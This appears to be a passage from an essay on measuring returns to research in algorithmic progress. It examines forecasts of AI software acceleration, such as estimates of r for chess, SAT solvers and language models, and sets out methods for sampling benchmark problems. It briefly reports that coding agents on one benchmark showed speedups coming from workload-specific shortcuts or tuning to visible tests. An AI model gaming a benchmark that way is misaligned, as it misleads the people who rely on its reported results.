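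Even the choice of test instances can affect r. Koch and colleagues found a ninefold gain for linear programs and a 50-fold gain for mixed-integer programs over about the same two decades. Dividing the growth rate of the gain by that of research input gives an r of about 1.5 for linear programs, and would give about 2.7 for mixed-integer programs if their research input grew equally fast.

### The need for data on research effort

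To estimate r, a researcher needs dated records of both research effort and progress, but many problems with a good record of progress lack a good record of effort.

Economists who study other technologies have the same difficulty. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated returns to research for the US economy and for several individual fields. In a passage that *Estimating Idea Production* quotes, they explain that they chose cases mainly by whether they had data on both research and results. They looked at many others they couldn't use.

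The economist William Nordhaus had compiled a series on the falling price of light. But Bloom and colleagues "did not know how to construct a research series" for all the work that made light cheaper, including work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

This requirement favours self-contained problems, where one group of researchers makes most of the improvements. AI research is probably more like research on lighting, since it draws on chip design, statistics and ever larger datasets. Leaving out some of the research effort biases the estimate of r upward if the uncounted research grew faster than the counted research, and downward if it grew more slowly.

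For the four kinds of software other than chess, *Estimating Idea Production* measures research input by counting the people who published papers on each subject. Computer vision improved more than twice as fast as SAT solvers, but its r is less than half as large because its number of authors grew much faster. The published figures imply continuously compounded growth in authors of about 64% a year for vision and 8% for SAT.

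The vision count includes only papers that also concern deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. That field was small in 2012, so it could grow very quickly. If a broader count of vision researchers had grown by 30% a year, the same progress would give an r of about 3. The researchers say their data is too sparse to show which count is better.

Chess has better records of effort because the Stockfish project tests its changes on a public platform. The researchers used the number of tests completed each day as the input. The input in the other rows is a number of people, so the five estimates don't all describe returns to the same input. The largest jump in Stockfish's efficiency also came from a neural network, and a count of chess tests leaves out most of the research that made neural networks useful.

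Chess has the best data but is one of the least economically important domains. If forecasters weighted estimates of r by compute share, chess would have almost no influence on the average, and they would have to rely on estimates that each rest on a single measurement.

Even long records of both effort and results may not show that research caused the progress. US economic data for every year from 1948 to 2014 give an r of about 0.25 to 0.32. But research and productivity rose together so steadily that the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. *Estimating Idea Production* couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect. It could rule this out for chess, but it didn't fully correct for the chance that people did more testing because progress looked promising. That problem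 is probably worse for AI, where rapid progress attracts a lot of investment.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When data is scarce, researchers often estimate r by dividing the average growth of efficiency by the average growth of research input. In chess, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. The full method, which uses the timing of the changes, gives 0.825, so the same records lead to opposite forecasts depending on the method.

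Simple division works when testing and efficiency both grow steadily. With an r of 0.825, growth of 23% a year in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the 55% growth in efficiency would have had to slow down eventually. Dividing 55% by 23% therefore overestimates the lasting return on research, because the 55% rate was temporary.

### How forecasting models choose their numbers

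Eth and Davidson (2025) asked in a Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, whether AI progress could keep accelerating through software improvements with hardware held fixed. They compared rates of progress in five areas: image recognition, translation, game playing, language models, and algorithms in general. The results for algorithms in general match Sherry and Thompson's census, in which close to half of the algorithm families barely improved.

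They gave language models the most weight because they thought an automated AI researcher was more likely to be a language model than any of the other algorithms, and because the study of language models used much more data than the other AI studies. Language models were also roughly in the middle of the five areas. They started with the eight-month doubling time for training and about four months for the cost of running a model, and settled on about six months for both. They considered the four-month figure too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

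A six-month doubling time means a fourfold gain each year. Since r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, it is then above 1 if research input grows less than fourfold a year. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which in their model means acceleration. If they had given most weight to the algorithm families that barely improved, r would have been close to zero however slowly research effort grew. Their argument for relying on language models is sensible, but it makes the forecast depend on a short period of exceptional investment.

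Forethought's later paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), estimated how large and fast such an acceleration might be. A commenter on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess, and saw no justification for the figure for diminishing returns to parallel research. The commenter worried that readers would take the formal presentation as a sign of strong evidence.

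Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Much of the probability was above 1, but the estimates again ranged from below 1 to above it. They thought the measures of research and results were very imperfect, so AI data alone doesn't remove the uncertainty.

Some models, such as *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, let users change the returns to investment in research and development. In GATE, better hardware and software make AI cheaper, AI then automates more work, and the extra output pays for more AI. According to its documentation, the model reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and doesn't show how gains vary with the scale of computation. Users can see how a forecast changes with r, but they can't use the model to determine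 which problem's r to enter.

### A calculation for current AI

The most recent of these models uses data from AI only. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set r at about 1. For progress they took the estimate that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality falls threefold a year. For research input they used roughly threefold yearly growth in both the staff of leading AI companies and the supply of chips, and then divided one growth rate by the other:

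r = ln(3)/ln(3) = 1

Cunningham and colleagues justify the division by pointing out that algorithmic progress in AI has been fairly smooth and steady. They left out a third input, the computation used to run AI systems for research, because they didn't know its share of spending and thought it was probably still small. They know that this input has recently grown much faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding systems had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues add that the estimate of progress dates from 2024, before most of this growth.

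These are reasonable choices for a first calculation. But their own list of estimates for algorithmic progress runs from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when the estimate includes every stage of development. If research input grew threefold in each case, r would range from about 0.4 to 2.1. So a forecaster who uses only AI data still has to choose which kind of progress to measure.

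Their model doesn't assume that AI has already taken over the research. It asks how much more research gets done when AI systems become slightly more capable, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The condition for acceleration is

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The figure of 6.5 comes from the relationship between training computation and the index. At that value, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

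To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues noted that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, said in a survey that using Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the effect per point to be growing.

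Using r from another kind of software changes the required effect:

| Source of r | r | Required rise in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 19% |
| Language models, as in the original calculation | 1 | 15% |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 14% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 10% |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 4% |

At 9% per point, only the SAT estimate would predict acceleration today. The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning are close enough that a modest error in the survey could change this result.

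In a 2026 note for METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's authors, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is better read as an example of how to do the calculation than as a firm forecast that progress won't accelerate.

### Computation for experiments

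Research on AI can also require much more computation than research on classical algorithms. In the SAT test by Fichte and colleagues, one solver's full run took at most 50 hours on one processor. An AI company may need thousands of chips to find out whether a new training method works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation for experiments and 10% for the final training of its released models.

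If the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers may have to wait for experiments. Suppose that research input combines labour L and computation for experiments E:

I = L^s × E^(1−s)

Here s is labour's share of research spending, assuming the company divides its budget efficiently. If L grows with A while E stays fixed, progress accelerates only when r is above 1/s. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With s at one third, r has to exceed 3, and only the SAT estimate does so among the five central estimates.

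The formula assumes that more labour can partly make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, more AI researchers would soon add almost nothing. An earlier attempt to measure how well labour and experiments can replace each other was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, E effectively grows with A and the threshold returns to 1. This seems convincing if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but less so if they have to test ideas at the size of the largest models, since companies would then keep making the experiments bigger.

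The findings of Gundlach and colleagues count against relying on small experiments, because the most valuable improvements saved much more computation at large scales. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computation and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the company has more computation. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more computation each year. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds.

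### Classical problems as a guide to AI

The best reason to consider classical problems is that future AI software may differ from today's. Eth and Davidson include algorithms in general partly to estimate how fast progress might be after a shift to a very different type of AI. Classical problems also have longer histories, which include the decades after the first large gains. A few years of rapid growth in AI can't show whether improvements will later become much harder to find.

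However, the history of a classical problem may be a poor guide to the returns on AI research. The feedback in the equation requires improvements in the systems that do the research, and a faster SAT solver doesn't provide more AI researchers, so the r for SAT is at best an analogy. Some classical problems have also reached proven limits. Research can't lower the worst-case growth rate of comparison sorting any further, but nobody has shown that training a language model is near a similar limit.

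Classical problems are more directly relevant to particular parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most on tasks where they can easily check whether a change worked, such as making existing code run faster. These gains may run out quickly. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI systems can't improve limit the total improvement. Suppose AI systems make half of the training computation a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other half. A forecaster who measured only the improved half would find enormous progress and a high r, even though the total cost of training had fallen by only about half.

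## How to build a better sample of problems

Pollsters can learn about a whole country from a thousand people because they choose them by a rule and correct for the ones who don't answer. A researcher could study algorithmic problems in much the same way, treating problems without usable records like people who don't answer.

### Deciding what to estimate

Before choosing any problems, the researcher has to decide what number the study should produce. "The rate of algorithmic progress" can mean several things:

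- Typical progress is the rate for a problem drawn at random from a list. Every problem on the list needs the same chance of selection, and the median is a reasonable summary.
- The saving on today's computing bill requires compute shares as well as speedups.
- A guide to AI needs problems that share stated features with AI research, such as costly experiments. The researcher should also check whether problems with those features really do improve at similar rates.

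In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) consider the goal of a benchmarking study as important as the study itself, because the goal determines which test cases, algorithms and statistics to use. They were surprised by how many scientific reports don't clearly explain their main question.

Kononova, van Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking that Matters* that reusing a test set built for another purpose can be misleading. Their main example is BBOB, a popular set of artificial landscapes. An optimisation program has to find the lowest point of each landscape by sampling it. One landscape is a round bowl and another is a very elongated one, so comparing a program's results on the two shows how well it copes with elongation. Researchers also use averages over all the landscapes to name a winning program, but these averages are a poor guide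 to performance in industry because nobody chose the landscapes to resemble industrial problems.

### Listing the problems before looking at the rates

The next step is to write down the sampling frame. A good frame for classical algorithms might combine Sherry and Thompson's textbook list with the tasks that take the most time in profiles of Google's and NERSC's computers. The researcher would merge duplicates, decide whether closely related tasks count as one problem, and publish the list before collecting any rates of improvement. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted to add a problem because somebody has reported a spectacular speedup on it.

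Recent tests of AI coding agents show how a sampling frame can bias the result. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its benchmark with three older ones, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, which take their tasks from changes that human programmers had already used to make a program faster. Such tasks are reasonable for testing whether an agent can match a programmer, but they would be a poor sample for estimating how much a typical program can improve, because they exclude programs that nobody had managed to speed up.

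The 32 tasks in Accelerate Bench come from six supercomputing competitions. Each starts from a working program and a workload, with no known improvement to copy. The sample may still be biased toward programs that can be sped up, since competition organisers presumably prefer them.

A sampling frame can also consist mostly of artificial problems. Kononova and colleagues describe a public directory of test problems for optimisation in which only 15 of the 63 entries correspond to problems inspired by real applications. A random sample from that directory would be representative of the directory, but a company could learn little from it about its own costs.

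### Drawing from every group

The researcher then sorts the listed problems by economic importance and by the quality of their records. Linear programming rates high on both, while chess has good records but little economic importance. Turning data into strings of bytes takes a noticeable share of Google's processor time, but there seems to be no comparable record of how fast the algorithms for this task improved.

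The sample should include problems from every group, chosen at random within the group. A researcher who wants to estimate the computing bill should include all the largest problems, because errors on those matter most. Problems with poor records cost the most to measure, so researchers are likely to skip them when money runs short. It would be better to measure fewer problems than to leave out a whole group.

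In *SELECTOR*, Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with 222 test problems from five established sets. They described each problem by 63 numerical features of its landscape and grouped similar problems without considering how any algorithm performed. They then compared three optimisation algorithms. One performed best on two of the original sets and another on a third, while the differences on the remaining two weren't statistically significant. A researcher could therefore have changed the conclusion by choosing a different set. When Cenikj and colleagues instead took one problem from each of 21 groups, repeated draws almost always gave the same result.

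However, a varied sample isn't necessarily representative. Six of the 21 groups contained only one problem each, so those six problems make up 29% of the new set but only 3% of the original 222. Such a set is useful for finding an algorithm's weaknesses, but an average over it gives unusual problems far too much weight. To estimate the average over all 222, the researcher would have to weight each result by the size of its group.

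Getting the same result repeatedly also doesn't prove that it is correct. With all 222 problems, one algorithm was significantly better than both of the others, but with 21 it was significantly better than only one. Twenty-one problems may have been too few to detect a real difference.

### Fixing the instances, sizes and scores

Each problem in the sample needs a set of instances. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recommend varied, representative instances with adjustable sizes and known best solutions. COSEAL, a network of researchers who study how to choose and tune algorithms automatically, gives similar advice. Its guidelines, *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), recommend a mix of difficulties and warn against choosing test problems to make a new method look good.

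Running problems at realistic sizes can take a lot of computing. The workloads in supercomputing competitions typically run for hours on many machines, so Liu and colleagues reduced them to fit on one. They made many of the final test inputs larger than those the agents could practise on, so a change that helps only on small inputs scores lower. A study of progress would be safer if it measured each problem at two or three sizes and reported all the results, because improvements to algorithms often help more on large inputs.

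Keeping some instances secret also helps. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), another test of coding agents, found that large speedups could come from measurement errors, shortcuts that exploited the particular workload, or tuning to the visible tests.

Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues want organisers to keep updating their test sets, which also discourages tuning. But frequent changes make it hard to follow progress over time. One solution is to run the same programs on both the old and the new set whenever the set changes, so that the two series of results can be connected.

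The scoring rule needs fixing too. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI systems that appear on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards ranked the systems in opposite order in 9 of the 28 pairs. Part of the reason was that SWE-fficiency's rule gives so much weight to tasks with low speedups that a system's ten worst tasks, out of 498, could carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight.

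In Accelerate Bench, even the winner depends on how the results are averaged. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the running time on the average task, compared with 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus had a slightly higher geometric mean speedup, at 3.94 to 3.83. Very large speedups raise the average saving little more than large ones do, since going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster raises the saving on a task only from 90% to 99%.

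Both averages are valid, but the researcher should choose the main one in advance, based on the quantity they want to measure. The report can also give the other averages, using equal weights and, where compute shares exist, the old and new baskets. It should also show how much progress varies between problems. *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* shows this kind of variation for solvers by graphing the share of test problems that each solver finishes within a given factor of the best time. A study of progress could similarly report the share of problems that became at least 2, 10 or 100 times faster to solve. If it also publishes the rate of progress for each problem, readers can apply their own weights.

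### Rerunning old programs

A sample drawn this way will contain many problems without usable records, so the researcher has to create some of the data. If an old program survives, the best option is usually to run it and a new one on the same machine and compare their performance.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) compares releases of SCIP, a solver for mixed-integer programs. Its developers built each version with the same compiler and reported separate results for the instances that both versions could solve.

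Using one compiler removes a source of error. When Liu and colleagues took one unchanged program for simulating molecules and varied only how they built and ran it, its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the original. A researcher who happened to pick bad settings for the old program and good ones for the new could report a sevenfold speedup without any algorithmic progress. It seems fairest to try several settings for each program and keep the best.

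Reruns mainly take computing time and the labour of getting old code to work. Koch and colleagues had 149 models that no old solver could finish within a day. Confirming this for one old solver takes 149 days of machine time and shows only that each speedup is larger than some minimum.

Even recent code can fail on a different machine. Chen and colleagues replayed human programmers' improvements for 740 tasks on four kinds of cloud computer. Six tasks failed to produce usable results on at least one of them, because of problems such as a missing data file or an instruction the processor didn't support. These programs were modern and came packaged for testing, so twenty-year-old software will surely fail more often.

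Small improvements are also hard to distinguish from noise. In SWE-Perf, the median improvement changed running time by only 0.03%, while the time saved on a task typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points between replays. Comparing programs from further apart in time helps, because progress of 2% a year is hard to detect after one year but compounds to a factor of about 1.5 after twenty.

Old published timings are a poor substitute for reruns. *Integer and Constraint Programming Revisited for Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares* (2021) compared its own running times for problems involving Latin squares (grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column) with some from about 2002. The researchers hoped to see how much software and hardware had improved, but for grids larger than 10 by 10, the old times were shorter than theirs, even though they came from an 866 MHz Pentium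 III. Two decades of progress are unlikely to have made the problem harder, so the two tests probably differed in some way that the old records don't show.

### Rebuilding old methods and asking for usage data

If the old program is lost, a programmer can rebuild the method from its paper, as Gundlach and colleagues did for language models. The programmer needs to know the field, and papers often leave out details that affect speed. The programmer also has to decide how much modern skill to apply. Eimer and colleagues say that an older method should get as much tuning as the new one. Equal tuning isolates the value of the new idea, but it may make the rebuilt program much faster than anything people had at the time.

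For methods that depend heavily on the hardware, it may be worth building two versions, one faithful to the paper and one adapted to modern machines. AI coding agents could reduce the work. But an agent might add a newer technique without anybody noticing, so the researcher should check the rebuilt program against any results the paper reported.

Researchers have to ask or pay companies and computing centres for compute shares, because reruns and rebuilt programs don't provide them. NERSC already publishes its profile, but a company may worry about revealing its costs or methods. It might agree to give rough bands, such as 1 to 5% of processor time, which would be enough for many purposes. The companies that agree may differ from those that refuse, and few are likely to have kept detailed logs from twenty years ago.

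Companies may not know much about their own problems. Kononova and colleagues cite a poll in which practitioners submitted 45 real optimisation problems. For roughly 80% of the problems, many important mathematical properties were unknown. For 20%, the practitioners didn't know of a solution that met all the constraints.

### Reweighting the problems that have records

Statistics can help with the gaps that remain. One method weights each measured problem by 1 divided by the chance that a similar problem has records.

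Suppose a sampling frame has 100 problems, 20 of which are commercially important. Records exist for 16 of these and 8 of the other 80. Among the problems with records, algorithms for the important ones doubled in speed five times in a decade, and algorithms for the others doubled once.

| Group | Problems | With records | Doublings per decade | Weight of each record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 20 | 16 | 5 | 20/16 = 1.25 |
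| Other | 80 | 8 | 1 | 80/8 = 10 |

The plain average over the 24 measured problems is (16 × 5 + 8 × 1)/24, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 29% a year. With the weights, the 16 important problems represent 20 problems and the other 8 represent 80, so the average is (20 × 5 + 80 × 1)/100, or 1.8 doublings, which is about 13% a year.

This assumes that, within each group, problems with records improve at the same average rate as problems without them, which could easily be false. If people kept records for those 8 minor problems because they had improved, and the other 72 didn't improve at all, the true average is 1.08 doublings, or only about 8% a year, assuming the important group is still representative. The method also needs at least some records in every group, and a complete frame to calculate the chance that a problem has records.

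The overall average can also be noisy. The 8 minor problems carry 80% of the weight, so an error of five doublings on one of them changes the average by half a doubling. Measuring a few more minor problems would reduce this noise more than measuring the rest of the important ones.

### Putting bounds on what is missing

In the other method, the researcher calculates the average twice, giving every unmeasured problem a low rate the first time and a high rate the second. This avoids guessing how the unmeasured problems compare with the measured ones.

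In the same example, 76 problems are unmeasured. Suppose the low rate is no progress and the high rate is ten doublings a decade, about the rate in Grötschel's production-planning example. The measured problems contribute 88 doublings in total, so the average across all 100 problems lies between 88/100 = 0.88 and (88 + 760)/100 = 8.48 doublings a decade, or between 6% and 80% a year.

The range is so wide because three quarters of the data is missing. It is still useful because it shows that the conclusion depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the unmeasured problems. The median would be even less certain. With more than half the problems unmeasured, it could be anywhere from no doublings to ten.

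The lower limit is fairly safe for the best known algorithms, since people can always go back to an older method. The upper limit is a judgement, and progress on some individual SAT instances has been much faster than ten doublings a decade.

Bounds on total computing time can be much tighter. Suppose the 24 measured problems took 90 of the workload's 100 hours with the old algorithms and now take 30. The other 76 problems took 10 hours and must now take between 0 and 10. The whole workload therefore takes between 30 and 40 hours, a speedup of between 2.5 and 3.3. Here the researcher doesn't need to assume a maximum rate of improvement, because no algorithm can take less than zero time.

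The same reasoning applies to missing results in Accelerate Bench. A safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs, and Liu and colleagues counted them as failures. Leaving those runs out would raise the model's average saving from 59.4% to 65.6%. If all three had saved the maximum of 100%, the average would have been 68.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 67.4%, which is between 59.4% and 68.8%, so the missing runs could in principle have changed which model came first.

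### AlgoTune and tasks from numerical libraries

AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark, could provide another sampling frame. It tests whether language models can write code that runs faster than widely used numerical libraries such as SciPy and scikit-learn. According to Epoch AI, experts in various fields contributed its 154 tasks, which include file compression, encryption and matrix calculations. Harbor's *algotune* page also lists battery scheduling and aircraft wing design.

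Library functions are a promising source of problems. Programmers add a function to a library because people need it, whether or not its algorithm has improved, and widely used libraries are better evidence of demand than a textbook. But experts chose AlgoTune's tasks rather than drawing them at random from the libraries. AlgoTune also gives compression, which takes up processor time throughout Google's data centres, the same weight as wing design.

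AlgoTune's main score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/speedup. This equals the overall speedup of a workload in which every task originally took the same amount of time. It is therefore a sensible measure of the effect on a computing bill, but only if equal shares of computing time are realistic.

On Stanford AIMS's *AlgoTune* page, which covers 18 models, a task instead counts as a success if the new code is at least as fast as the reference, so a 1.01x speedup counts as much as a 100x speedup. Even under this rule, the page doesn't classify the benchmark as saturated.

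*Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?* (2026) summarises the AlgoTune results, in which models achieved only modest speedups over mature libraries and found no new algorithmic improvements. It also reports its own experiments, in which an agent lowered the expected asymptotic complexity of one computation and beat an algorithm designed by experts. These findings are compatible because a single success shows that an agent can find a better algorithm, while AlgoTune measures performance across 154 tasks.

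AlgoTune measures how much faster new code can be than today's libraries, rather than how much the libraries have improved. A historical version could measure progress in the algorithms people use by running releases of the same library from different years on the same tasks.

### When a convenience sample is enough

This work isn't needed if the question is about one problem. A researcher who wants to know whether chess programs are still improving should use the excellent chess records, even though chess is an unusual problem. The instances still have to suit the question. Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page describes a test that takes its 40 tasks from past programming contests. It can measure how well AI systems do in those contests, but a delivery company would want results on its own routes.

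Convenience samples can also be better for studying how progress happens. Most problems in a random sample would lack the records needed to estimate returns to research effort. A few well-documented problems can at least show whether progress came in jumps or whether it slowed as the algorithms got better. Even a biased record may give the right trend if the bias stays about the same from year to year.
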